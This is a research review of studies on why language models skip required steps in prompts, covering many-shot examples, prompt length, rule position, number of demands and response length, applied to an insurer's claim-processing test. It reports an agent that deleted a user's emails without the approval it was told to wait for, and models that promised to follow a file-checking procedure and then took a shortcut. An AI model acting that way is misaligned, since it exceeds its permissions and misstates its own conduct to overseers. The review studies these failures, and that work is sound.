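Models can break more instructions even when the examples in the prompt are complete. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (Honda, Murakami and Zhang, 2025) compared prompts with 8 worked examples to prompts with hundreds. Each example contained a question, an explanation and an answer. The system prompt told the model to follow the examples and to end with "Answer:" and its final answer.

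On two academic tests in mathematics and one in science, GPT-4.1 did not improve when given 250 or 400 examples instead of 8, and overall it did worse. The researchers read the responses and found more errors in the output format with more examples, although every example showed the right format. They don't report the number of errors for either prompt. They tentatively suggest that the longer input distracted the model from the format, and that this caused part of the drop in accuracy.

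If that is right, some of the answers counted as wrong were correct but in the wrong form. A score that was lenient about format would have shown how many. These would be formatting faults, not skips, but the insurer should still take the result seriously, because a model that fails to label its answer correctly after 400 demonstrations might also fail to quote a clause.

The explanation is still untested. Going from 8 to 400 examples also lengthens the prompt and moves the question further from the system prompt. Distance is the least likely cause, since the last example shows the correct format right before the question. Testing eight examples padded with filler text to the length of the 400-example prompt, as in the grid of prompts described earlier, would help separate the effect of the number of examples from that of prompt length.

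Another older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had mixed results on the same tests:

| Test | 8 examples | 250 or 400 examples |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| GPQA (science) | 57.1% | 56.7% |

The only sizeable drop is on MATH500, where there were just 100 test questions, so it could be chance.

More examples did help on other tasks. On eight puzzle and language tasks, GPT-4.1's average accuracy rose from 87.1% with 8 examples to 91.0% with 100 or 150, while the prompt grew from about 2,300 tokens to 42,000. Honda and colleagues had picked these tasks because many examples worked better than few in a trial run, so the gain doesn't show what would happen on a typical task.

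Response lengths on one of the eight tasks suggest that GPT-4.1 did not often skip the explanation. In this task, the model judges whether a logical expression is true or false, and its average response was 153 tokens long with 8 examples and 144 with 150. A bare "Answer: True" takes only a few tokens, so frequent skipping would have lowered the average much further. Skipping the explanation in about 6% of responses would account for the difference, but so would slightly shorter explanations throughout.

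Honda and colleagues also replaced the examples with a "cheat sheet", a summary that the model wrote after reading all of them, followed by two examples to show the format. Accuracy on the eight tasks was 90.0%, close to the result with all the examples, and the prompt was about 2,000 tokens long. With eight format examples instead of two, accuracy was 89.6%. Two examples therefore seem to be enough to show the format for these tasks, although the researchers don't separately report format error rates for each prompt.

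Newer models also break format rules even when the prompt includes examples. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* asked DeepSeek V4.1-Flash to answer reasoning questions directly in a box, after showing it five examples. In 20.0% of its replies, the box held no answer. This doesn't show whether the examples helped or hurt, because there is no comparable figure for other numbers of examples.

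### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Several studies have found that correct examples can make models give more wrong answers. None counted skipped steps, so their results are evidence about lenient accuracy and only indirectly about the strict-lenient gap.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave five small open-weight reasoning models examples of long worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. For each test problem, a search program chose the solutions to the most similar problems. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by as much as 35%. On a science test, three examples lowered accuracy by 4 to 8%.

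The models sometimes copied steps that didn't apply. One worked solution split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums of about 18. The new problem used the same digits but was about divisibility by 22, and the model still concluded that both sums had to be 18. In other cases, the model failed to apply a useful method from the example. When Wang and colleagues let the models see the example during reasoning but removed it before the models wrote the answer, accuracy recovered part of the way to its level without examples.

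In the insurer's case, this kind of copying might produce a response whose clause and calculation both come from a worked claim. The response would look complete, but searching it for the clause that applies to the current claim would reveal the error.

Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tested prompts with up to 128 examples that included written reasoning. Models without a separate reasoning phase, including Llama 3.3 70B, gave unstable results on mathematics and often got worse as the number of examples grew. Reasoning models generally improved. On geometry problems, Qwen3-14B scored 66.2% with 16 examples and 73.1% with 128.

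Wang and colleagues compared a few examples with none, while Chung and colleagues compared many with fewer, so both results may hold even though they seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues also used examples similar to the question. Chung and colleagues found that on reasoning tasks, examples chosen this way did worse than dissimilar or unselected ones, possibly because problems that look alike can need different methods.

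Qwen3-14B also wrote 24% less hidden reasoning with 128 examples than with 16, while its accuracy went up. Chung and colleagues think the examples had taught it the procedure, so it had less to work out. If a model shortened its visible response in the same way, it might leave out part of the written calculation and still get the amount right. This would widen the strict-lenient gap, but the study didn't examine whether it happens.

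The order of the examples also matters. When Chung and colleagues put the same examples in five different orders, accuracy on reasoning tasks varied more between orders as the number of examples grew. An insurer that compares 3 worked claims with 30 should therefore try several orders of each set, or it may mistake the effect of one unlucky order for the effect of the number of examples.

Examples can also lower accuracy when their number and length barely change. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 sentences labelled as positive or negative, then edited some and updated the labels to match. For example, "I can say […] that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say […]", with the label "negative". All the examples were still correct, but accuracy on ordinary sentences fell, sometimes below what it was with no examples. The drop tended to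 be larger for smaller models and when more examples were edited.

Qiu and colleagues therefore distinguish whether an example is correct from whether it is useful, which they define by what happens when it is removed:

> usefulness of an example = error rate without it − error rate with it

An insurer could calculate usefulness from the skip rate instead of the error rate. If the model skips the calculation in 12% of responses with all 30 worked claims and in 9% after the insurer removes one of them, that claim has a usefulness of 9 − 12 = −3 points. Such a claim might contain every step and still raise the skip rate, for example because its calculation is so short that it barely looks like one. With 500 responses for each prompt, a 3-point difference could be chance, so the insurer would have to repeat the comparison before attributing the difference to the claim.

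Even a correct decision can lead a model to skip a check. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 small open-weight models in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*. After one correct precedent, the models were more likely to carry the decision over to a similar case without checking it. Adding three more precedents had little further effect.

### Counting before the answer

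Most required steps bear on the answer, so when a model skips one, it is hard to tell whether it overlooked the instruction or didn't need the step. Using a step with no content partly avoids this problem. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023) used such a step for another purpose, to test whether models answer better after writing meaningless text. The model had to count to 10 and then give the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The prompt included three worked examples, each with the count from 1 to 10 followed by the answer.

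These examples showed a very easy step in full, but Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 often got the count wrong, for instance by leaving out a number when counting to 20. The post doesn't say how often this happened, or whether the models ever left out the count altogether. A count with a missing number is a step done badly rather than a skipped step. Both models are long obsolete, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

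Later work can't show whether newer models do better at this. In Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, the user's message already contains the count after the problem and the model must answer immediately, so it has no counting step to skip. The prompt also includes 10 worked examples in the same form. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of competition problems without the count and 51% with a count from 1 to 300.

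The 2023 design would still make a good test of complete examples. The insurer could ask for a count to 10 before each amount and show it in either 3 or 30 worked claims, with filler text in the shorter prompt to make the lengths equal. A program can check the count perfectly, and the number of examples doesn't change how hard the claim is. But the result might not apply to the clause, because the model only has to repeat a count that is the same in every example, while it has to find a different clause for each new claim.

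## Testing whether length, position or the number of demands is to blame

Besides copying from incomplete worked examples or relying on facts from training, a model might leave out the clause for any of five reasons. Each of the five would produce a different test result.

| Explanation | What changes in the test | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Length itself | The amount of filler text, with the instruction next to the claim | More filler leads to more skips |
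| Position | The place of the instruction, at the same total length | The skip rate depends on where the instruction is |
| Number of demands | The number of required steps | The model skips each step more often when there are more of them |
| Competing work | The amount or difficulty of other work, with the same steps | Harder claims lead to more skips |
| Length of the response | The number of claims the model answers in one response | Skips become more common towards the end |

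Researchers have run experiments on all five, but most of them counted wrong answers instead of missing steps.

### Length itself

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* provides the best evidence that length alone does harm. Du and colleagues used essays to pad multiple-choice problems to 30,000 tokens and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. The model could still recite the evidence word for word for 970 of 1,000 problems, about as many as without the padding, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%.

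Blank space reduced accuracy less than essays did, but accuracy still fell. The researchers then masked the filler in two small models so that the models could not attend to it. The only remaining difference from the short version was that the question came thousands of positions after the evidence. Masking requires access to a model's internals, so the commercial models were tested with blank space instead. The table shows accuracy in percent without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it.

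| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, masked | Mistral 7B, masked | GPT-4o, blank space | Gemini 2.0, blank space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 97.0 → 47.0 | 66.0 → 32.0 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| School arithmetic | 86.1 → 66.5 | 64.5 → 49.4 | 87.8 → 80.8 | 83.2 → 89.4 |
| Multiple choice | 62.8 → 41.7 | 53.8 → 42.0 | 82.4 → 81.4 | 81.9 → 78.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 → 7.3 | 34.8 → 26.9 | 68.3 → 65.2 | 86.0 → 84.2 |

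The small models lost a lot of accuracy, while two commercial models lost little. A third commercial model, a version of Claude Sonnet, lost 67.6 points on multiple choice but at most 6 points on the other tests. The published results for this model are identical on two different tests, so its figures are doubtful.

Distance between the evidence and the question doesn't explain all of the loss in accuracy. When Du and colleagues put the blank space first and the evidence right before the question, the small models' accuracy still fell by up to 20%.

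These experiments measured only wrong answers, and a wrong answer doesn't always involve a skipped step. In one published example, the problem gives x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and asks for x3. With 25,000 blank tokens before the question, the model wrote out five numbered steps, stated that x2 equals 100, and then concluded that it could not determine x3 because it didn't have x2. If the prompt had required a written calculation, this response would have contained one, so it would have lowered lenient accuracy without adding to the strict-lenient gap.

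*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* reached a different result. The models received a set of simple items and had to give one total, such as the number of positive film reviews. The researchers used only items that every model had judged correctly when given alone. Success declined slowly up to about 100 items and then collapsed. With 1,000 items or more, none of the 16 models got the total right more than 40% of the time.

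To test whether length was the cause, the researchers padded each item from an average of 136 tokens to 326. For the same number of items, the success rate stayed about the same, and the padding's position within the item made little difference. Success had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with length, where −1 would mean that success always falls as the other quantity rises. The correlation with length partly reflects the number of items, because prompts with more items are longer. Among prompts with the same number of items, it was close to zero, between −0.05 and 0.12.

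As with required steps, each extra item is another chance to fail. If its errors were independent, a model that judges 99.9% of items correctly would get every item right in 61% of runs with 500 items and 14% of runs with 2,000.

In another version of the test, the models had to write a verdict for each item before giving the total, so the verdicts were a required step. They left out items in 171 of 4,620 runs, almost always when there were 500 or more items. Only 27 of those responses suggested processing the items in batches. The omissions count as skips, but some may be false skips, because the output limit was 20,000 tokens, which allows ten tokens per item for a set of 2,000. The published count doesn't show how many of the 171 responses still had the right total.

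*CL-bench Life* (2026), a test from Tencent and Fudan University, also found only a weak link between length and success. It has 405 tasks about material such as group chats, personal notes and fitness logs, with 5,400 to 170,800 tokens each. A response passes only if it meets every item on a checklist averaging 13 items. GPT-5.4 passed 19.3% of all tasks and 23.1% of those with more than 32,000 tokens, its best result for any range of lengths. But with reasoning turned off, several models did worse as the material got longer.

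However, each length range contains different tasks, so this isn't a controlled test. Nearly all the material above 32,000 tokens must be activity records, because the other two categories stop at about 35,000. Activity records include game logs, on which GPT-5.4 passed 30.4% of tasks, so the tasks with the longest material may be easier.

The checklist scores don't separate skipped steps from wrong content either. The researchers sorted the failed responses and found that, depending on the model, 35% to 45% ignored relevant information and 76% to 84% misused it. Some did both. Ignoring a fact in the material is also different from leaving out a step that the prompt requires.

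### How the results on length fit together

The two padding experiments changed length by very different amounts. Du and colleagues added up to 30,000 tokens to problems that were mostly a few hundred tokens long or less. Padding each item to 326 tokens made the multi-item prompts only 2.4 times as long, so a prompt with 100 items grew from about 14,000 tokens to 33,000. In the tests on small models, much of the loss had occurred by 7,000 tokens, so doubling a prompt that is already long may do little further harm.

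The models also differed. Two small models from 2024 lost the most from padding, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost little. The multi-item padding test left out the most expensive models but included several much stronger than Llama 3.1 8B, such as DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 Nano. Tasks in *CL-bench Life* vary so much in difficulty that a small effect of length could easily go unnoticed.

So length alone can make a model less accurate, especially a weak one. For stronger models, the extra work that usually comes with a longer prompt probably matters more. None of this shows that length makes a model skip required steps.

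### Position

The best-known result on position comes from *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 study that Kutomanov summarises. It tested models on questions about a set of documents, moving the document with the answer to different places in the prompt. Accuracy was highest when that document was at the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5 answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from memory, without any documents, and did worse than that when the document with the answer was in the middle.

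GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and finding a fact is a different task from obeying a standing rule. A claim about a burst pipe shares words with the clause on escaping water, which helps the model find the clause, but nothing in the claim points to the instruction to copy that clause.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested whether Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, follows a standing rule. Claude Code reads a file of project rules at the start of each session. One rule required it to begin every function (a named block of code) that it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked", and a program checked each function for the comment. In sessions without the rules file, the agent never wrote this comment in 1,669 functions, so any such comment in the other sessions was a response to the rule.

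A comment doesn't affect how code runs, so the missing comments are a direct measure of skipping. The study doesn't mark individual functions as correct or incorrect, so it has no strict-lenient gap. It does measure how many of the project's automated tests the code passed. After accounting for differences between tasks, this number had no detectable relationship with how often the agent wrote the comment.

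These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 50 sessions for each version of the file:

| Lines in the file | Line with the rule | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Near the top | 60.0% |
| 100 | Near the top | 65.2% |
| 250 | 2 | 67.7% |
| 500 | Near the top | 64.0% |
| 250 | 63 | 63.2% |
| 250 | 128 | 64.0% |
| 250 | 187 | 64.0% |
| 250 | 250 | 61.8% |

The agent left out the comment in about a third of functions, whatever the size of the file and wherever the rule was in it. McMillan also looked for a dip in the middle of the file and found none. The statistical analysis favours no effect of size over an effect by about ten to one. The data rule out position differences of more than about 6 percentage points, but not smaller ones. The agent wrote the comment 5.9 points more often when the rule was on line 2 than when it was on line 250, so putting the rule at the top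 of the file may help slightly.

Even contradicting the rule in a second file made almost no difference. The agent wrote the required comment in 64.1% of functions when the second file told it not to put comments inside functions, and in 63.7% when the second file didn't contradict the rule.

This test covers a narrow range of lengths and positions. A 500-line file probably has only several thousand tokens. The agent also reads the whole file at the start, before the code it will work on, so moving the rule from line 2 to line 250 hardly changes its place in the full session. The result doesn't show what would happen if the insurer put its instruction in the middle of a 40-page policy. In the insurer's grid, the instruction moves much further, by about 10,000 tokens, between "Some filler" and "Some filler, instruction last".

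There may also be no single best place for instructions. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Eliav with 10 to 160 rules, in which some models did better with the rules in the system prompt and others with the rules in the user's message.

### The number of demands

The IFScale test increases the number of demands while keeping each one simple. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 exact words from a list. With 500 words required, the best model included 68% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which reason before answering, were almost perfect up to about 150 required words and then declined. GPT-4.1 declined steadily from the start, and GPT-4o declined quickly.

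Leaving out a required word resembles skipping a step more than giving a wrong answer does. The program distinguishes omissions from near misses, such as writing "accountable" instead of "accountability". As the list of required words grew, omissions came to make up most of the errors. With 500 words, Llama 4 Scout left out about 35 words for every one it altered.

Most models' reports remained coherent, according to a judging model, so a reader checking only their quality would not have noticed the missing words. The exceptions were o3 and o4-mini. When given 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list.

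Prompt length is unlikely to explain these results. Each instruction is one short line, so 500 of them total perhaps 5,000 tokens, about half the length of the insurer's 30 worked claims. But a report with more required words also has to be longer, so the test doesn't fully separate the number of demands from the length of the response.

IFScale also shows that position within the list affects errors. Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate for the last third of the list by the rate for the first third. The ratio was low for short lists and peaked around 150 to 200 words, where models broke later instructions more often than earlier ones. Above 300 words, the ratio fell to between 1.0 and 1.5 for most models because they were missing words throughout the list. Position may therefore matter most when a model is just starting to fail. That would fit McMillan's results, where the agent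 had far fewer rules to follow.

Newer models can follow many more of these instructions. Arize, which sells software for monitoring and testing AI agents, reran IFScale in May 2026 and published the results in a blog post that also promotes its product. It first retested three of the original models, and their scores were within 3 points of the original results for short lists and within about 10 points for 500 words. The new models did so well with 500 words that Arize had to expand the vocabulary to 10,000.

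| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | Included 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, with one dip at 4,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Did very well up to 5,000, then often used up its output on hidden reasoning and returned little or no report |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Included about half of 5,000 words, and sometimes refused the whole request |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Began leaving out words at about 750 and missed nearly half of 2,000 |

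Refusals and empty reports are not skips, so the curves mix different kinds of failure. The project also made only 92 calls to GPT 5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, spread over many list lengths. The original test had picked the 500 candidate words that were hardest for a model to produce, so the words Arize added may be easier.

A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still misses 50, so a strict score that required every word would count it as a failure. But the insurer asks for only two steps, far fewer than the number at which any of these models began to fail, so if a current model skips the clause, the number of demands is probably not the reason. Finding and copying the right clause is harder than including a given word, however, so the limits for words don't apply directly to such steps.

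### Competing work

A model may also leave out a step because the rest of the task is demanding. Mittal compares this to prospective memory, the psychologists' term for remembering to do something at a later moment, such as posting a letter on the way home. People do this less reliably when they are busy. The measure is a simple difference:

> loss = compliance with the rule alone − compliance with the same rule and an added task

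The rules came from IFEval. The "alone" prompt already contained a writing task, such as an essay in capital letters, and Mittal added a second task to it. The table shows the loss in percentage points.

| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (compliance) | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 3.9 | 6.3 | 1.1 |
| Multiple-choice question | 4.1 | 11.8 | 2.7 |
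| One arithmetic problem | 2.5 | 10.7 | 7.0 |
| Three arithmetic problems | 15.0 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Five arithmetic problems | 3.8 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| Summary of a news article | 8.6 | 10.4 | 2.1 |

Every added task lowered compliance, although many of the smaller losses could be due to chance. The prompts averaged fewer than 900 tokens even with the news article, so compliance can fall without a long prompt. But the losses don't grow steadily with the amount of work. For o4-mini and Llama, five arithmetic problems lowered compliance less than three did. These two conditions had few prompts, so the results are imprecise. For o4-mini, the 95% interval for compliance runs from 61% to 80% with three problems and from 71% to 92% with five.

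The kind of rule made a larger difference. When Mittal added one arithmetic problem, compliance with a rule to end on an exact phrase fell by 50 points for DeepSeek and 17 for each of the other two models. Compliance with a rule to use a set number of bullet points fell by 44, 12 and 11 points. Compliance with bans on particular words did not fall for any model. Mittal tested each kind of rule on only six prompts, so the individual figures are rough.

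Mittal's explanation is that a ban applies to every word the model writes, while a closing phrase comes due only after hundreds of tokens of other work. Another possible reason is that the prompts ask for an essay that ends with a certain phrase and then add, in effect, "please also solve this problem". A model that writes the essay, ends it with the phrase and then solves the problem has arguably done what the user wanted, but the program checks the end of the whole response and marks it as a failure. Bullet points in the second answer can also add to the count. A ban on a word has no such ambiguity, so part of the difference between the kinds of rule may come from the scoring.

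Only some of the format failures the study measured resemble skipped steps. For example, leaving out a required postscript is an omission, but writing the wrong number of bullet points is a formatting error. The main results also report compliance and task accuracy separately, so they don't show how many responses solved the problem but broke the rule.

The insurer can avoid the ambiguity by asking the model for the clause and the calculation for each claim, then comparing simple claims with ones that involve several items and deductibles, while keeping the required steps and prompt length the same.

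### The length of the procedure and of the response

Longer procedures give a model more steps to carry out and usually more text to write. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on arithmetic procedures with 5 to 95 steps. Each step was a single operation on earlier results, such as adding the last two. The average accuracy of the first answer fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95.

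The drop in accuracy doesn't show that models carry out each step less reliably when the procedure is long. If a model had the same chance of getting every step right, 63% accuracy over 5 steps would mean about 91% per step, and accuracy over 95 steps would be close to zero. Actual accuracy fell less than that. But the average combines strong and weak models, and easy and hard operations, so it can't show that models become more reliable either.

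Some of the difficulty also came from the arithmetic. Repeated multiplication produced numbers as large as 10¹⁹⁰, and accuracy was 35 points higher for addition and subtraction than for multiplication and division. Keeping track of earlier results added to the difficulty. Average accuracy fell by 24 points when a step could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent ones.

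Panda and colleagues also counted the steps the models wrote out. Between the 5-step and 95-step procedures, the share of responses with too few written steps rose by 53.8 points for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 45.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It rose by only 2.7 points for gpt-oss-120b, probably because that model often answered almost immediately without writing any steps. Other models also answered early in their output, but they wrote all the steps first and continued with much more text afterwards. On average, the share of responses with a readable final answer fell by 25 points.

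The prompt asked the models to return only the final number, so leaving steps out of the text doesn't violate an instruction, even though it looks like skipping. The accuracy figures measure how often the answers are wrong, and the step counts show only that the written work becomes less complete as the procedure grows.

Kutomanov's word-replacement test separates some of these factors for GPT-4o mini, the only model it covers. The model can apply up to about 37 or 38 rules in general with 95% of replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needs replacing. With 8 rules and a text of 8 different words, where every word needed replacing, it got about half the replacements right. With 8 rules and 64 different words, it got nearly all of them right, even though the text was longer.

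Position in the response also mattered. Far into a long answer, each doubling of the distance from the start divided the odds of a correct replacement (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 14. Near the start of the answer, the length of the whole text mattered more. Beyond about 270 words, each doubling of the text divided the odds by about five. The length of the response can't explain this drop, because the model had written very little by then. These figures describe wrong replacements by a small model from 2024, not skipped steps.

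McMillan counted skips directly in coding sessions with a newer model, Sonnet 4.6. For each further function the model wrote in a session, the odds that it included the required comment fell by an average of 5.6%. If the chance started at 80%, it would be 69% after ten more functions and 56% after twenty. The size of the rules file and the position of the rule had no clear effect.

The decline varied widely between tasks. When the agent built an analytics dashboard, the odds of it including the comment fell by about 17% per function, but when it added a login system there was no overall decline. The pattern also depended on the type of file. In the dashboard task, the comment appeared in 98% of component-file functions that were among the first three the agent wrote, 66% of those written 4th to 15th, and 14% of those written 16th to 23rd. In page and layout files, the rate stayed high throughout.

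In sessions with at least one omission, the agent typically first left out the comment at the fourth function. It still wrote the comment in 55% of the functions after that, so it hadn't simply lost the rule.

McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data and had not planned to test for it, so the finding needs to be replicated. The cause is also unknown. The rule gets further away as the session grows, and functions without the comment may serve as examples for the next ones. Later functions may also be of a different kind, or the agent may deliberately omit the comment when it decides a small component doesn't need one.

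The insurer could better isolate the effect of response length by putting 20 claims in one prompt and asking for all the answers in one response. If it shuffles the order, each claim will sometimes come first and sometimes last. The prompt length, the required steps and the mix of claims stay the same, and only each claim's place in the response changes. If the model copies the clause for a burst pipe when that claim comes first but not when it comes twentieth, the policy's length can't be the reason.

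## Telling a forgotten step from one the model chose to leave out

Shuffling the 20 claims would show when the model leaves out the clause, but not why. The prompt contained the instruction, and there are four main explanations for the omission.

| Account | What happened | What should make skips rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Lost influence | The surrounding text weakened the instruction's effect or pushed it out of the context window | Moving the instruction next to the claim |
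| Unnecessary step | The model could get the amount without writing the step, and left it out | Making the answer depend on the step, or saying who needs it |
| Hidden step | The model did the step in its hidden reasoning and did not repeat it | Switching the reasoning off |
| Own judgment | The model tends to soften or avoid this content even when the prompt orders it | Using a clause with nothing objectionable in it |

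Saying that a model "chose" to leave out a step means that the instruction still affects its responses, and that whether it skips the step depends on things like the step's usefulness. This describes only the model's behaviour and doesn't imply that it is aware of anything.

The missing steps in the 129 correct responses may have several causes. The tests below therefore compare skip rates between prompts and can't show why a step is missing from an individual response.

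### Asking for the instruction after the skip

After each skip, the insurer can ask the model, "What did your instructions tell you to write before the answer?" If the reply doesn't name the clause, the instruction has probably dropped out of the context window, or the model can't find it among so much text. Either would be consistent with the instruction having lost its influence on the output.

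Even if the model names the clause when asked, the instruction may have had no influence on its earlier response, because the question directs the model to the instruction and a claim about a burst pipe doesn't. In the padding experiments by Du and colleagues, models could likewise recite evidence and still fail to use it.

If a question tells the model what the rule was, the answer can't show whether the model had forgotten it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion but wait for approval. It started deleting them without approval. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the rule seems to have been lost while the agent was compressing a large inbox. When Yue asked whether it remembered the rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", but her question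 had just told it what the rule was.

The insurer should also ask the model to restate the instruction after complete responses. If the model names the clause 98% of the time both after skips and after complete responses, its ability to restate the instruction doesn't explain the skips.

Removing the instruction is a better test of its influence. With the long prompt, 311 of the 500 responses included every step. If no responses do without the instruction, it must still have a strong effect on average. McMillan's coding sessions without the rules file showed this pattern. The instruction may still have had no effect on some individual responses.

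### Making the answer depend on the step

The clauses on escaping water and storm damage give the same amount for the $3,200 kitchen floor but different amounts for a $9,000 repair. The insurer can run the same claims with both repair costs and check whether the model copies the clause more often when the choice of clause changes the amount.

A larger claim might also reduce skips for some other reason. To check, the insurer can raise the storm limit from $5,000 to $10,000 in a second version of the policy, so that both clauses give $8,500. These made-up results show how often the clause is missing:

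| Repair cost | Storm limit $5,000 | Storm limit $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $3,200 | 26% | 26% |
| $9,000 | 8% | 25% |

The choice of clause affects the amount only in the bottom left cell. If skips were less frequent only in that cell, that would suggest that the model leaves out the clause when it isn't needed. If the rate were 8% in both bottom cells, the size of the claim would be the more likely cause. If all four rates were about equal, the model might still be treating the written clause as unnecessary, because it can find the right clause in its hidden reasoning without copying it.

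A written step doesn't prove that the answer came from it either. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of questions that people find easy, examined 132 failures to carry out simple text procedures, mostly by small models. In 42 of them, the response worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

Models can also skip a step they need. *MultiVerse* (2026) gave agents tasks that were meant to require information only the user had. In 29.5% of attempts, the agent finished after one turn without a reply from the user. The agents may have treated asking as unnecessary, or they may not have noticed that information was missing.

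### Giving a reason for the step

The insurer can add the sentence "The employee who approves the payment needs the clause to check the amount" to the instruction. The insurer also needs a control prompt with a neutral sentence of the same length in the same place, such as "The clauses in the policy have numbers and headings that show what they cover."

If only the reason reduces skips, the model was probably treating the step as unnecessary, though the result could also fit the own-judgment account if the reason answers an objection. If both sentences reduce skips equally, the extra words may be making the instruction more prominent. If neither reduces skips, the instruction may still have lost its influence, because the reason is in the same place and may have lost its influence too.

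### Switching hidden reasoning off

Suppose that with reasoning on, the written calculation is missing from 30% of responses and 88% of the amounts are right. The insurer then runs the same claims with reasoning off.

| Calculation missing | Amounts right | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 87% | The model had been doing the sum in its hidden reasoning and now writes it out |
| 30% | 65% | The model needed its hidden reasoning for the sum but doesn't write the sum in either case |
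| 30% | 88% | The model doesn't need the reasoning to get the amount, which fits an unnecessary step but also lost influence |
| 50% | 88% | The reasoning had been helping the model follow the instruction |

Reasoning gives the model a place to do the step out of sight, but it can also help the model follow the instruction, as it did in the tests by Camassa and Shiller. These effects can cancel out, so an unchanged skip rate doesn't rule out that the model is doing the step in its reasoning.

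This test isn't possible with every model. According to *Getting the most out of Opus 5.5 in Claude and Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 thinks before every reply, so the insurer can at most compare less reasoning with more. The prompt must also clearly ask for a written calculation, or the test will count some replies as skipping a step that the prompt didn't clearly require.

### What models promised and what they did

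*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compared what models said they would do with logs of what they did. In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files by opening each one individually, but they also had a tool that could process all the files at once.

> compliance gap = share of sessions in which the model promises to follow the procedure − share in which it follows it

With the default wording, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it would follow the procedure in all ten sessions, then used the shortcut in all ten. No model followed the procedure in any default session. The table shows the average compliance in percent for each wording, with ten sessions per cell.

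| Model | "Check these files" (default) | "Do NOT batch read" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 93 | 70 | 60 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 48 | 62 |

The zeros are weaker evidence against the models than they seem. The paper gives the default wording only as "check these files", so it's unclear how firmly the prompt required the models to open the files individually. When the prompt explicitly ruled out batch reading, four of the six models complied at least 90% of the time.

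The insurer needs the neutral sentence because extra words can evidently change behaviour without justifying the step. In three models, mentioning a deadline raised compliance from 0% to 100%, even though a deadline is, if anything, a reason to take the shortcut.

In 192 sessions, Shin also tested the instruction's position by putting it in the system prompt, in the user's message or with the tools, or by repeating it. Compliance was 26% when the instruction came with the tools and 55% in what appear to be the other placements. The wording of the request explained 35.8% of the variation in compliance, and position explained 8.9%.

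That ratio depends on which wordings and positions Shin chose. The wordings ranged from a vague request to an explicit ban, so they were bound to produce large differences. "Position" here means the part of the prompt that contains the instruction, not how many pages separate it from the question. So the result doesn't show that wording would matter four times as much as position in a 40-page policy.

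Other experiments are easier to explain if the models judged the step unnecessary than if the instruction had lost its influence. Removing the batch tool raised average compliance from 0% to 74.7%, although Llama reached only 24%. In all 30 sessions with the default wording, the models complied after a single correction, so they were able to follow the procedure. But a correction both repeats the instruction and signals that it matters, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right.

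Compliance also varied greatly between procedures:

| Required procedure | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% |
| Find and mask personal data before analysing it | 4% |
| Read three sources individually and compare them before giving a verdict | 20% |
| Read a file and report on it before going on to the next | 63% |
| Record a reason for each decision | 97% |

The models had no batch tool in the task with personal data, so a convenient shortcut can't explain every failure. The insurer's clause and calculation are most like the recorded reasons, because all of these are text in the response. Models may therefore skip the clause and calculation less often than they skip separate file reads.

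The clause is also easier to check, because anyone can see whether a response contains it. When nine people read transcripts without the tool logs, their majority verdict was wrong for all 15 sessions in which the model had followed the procedure. Checking an instruction such as "read the whole policy first" would similarly require a log.

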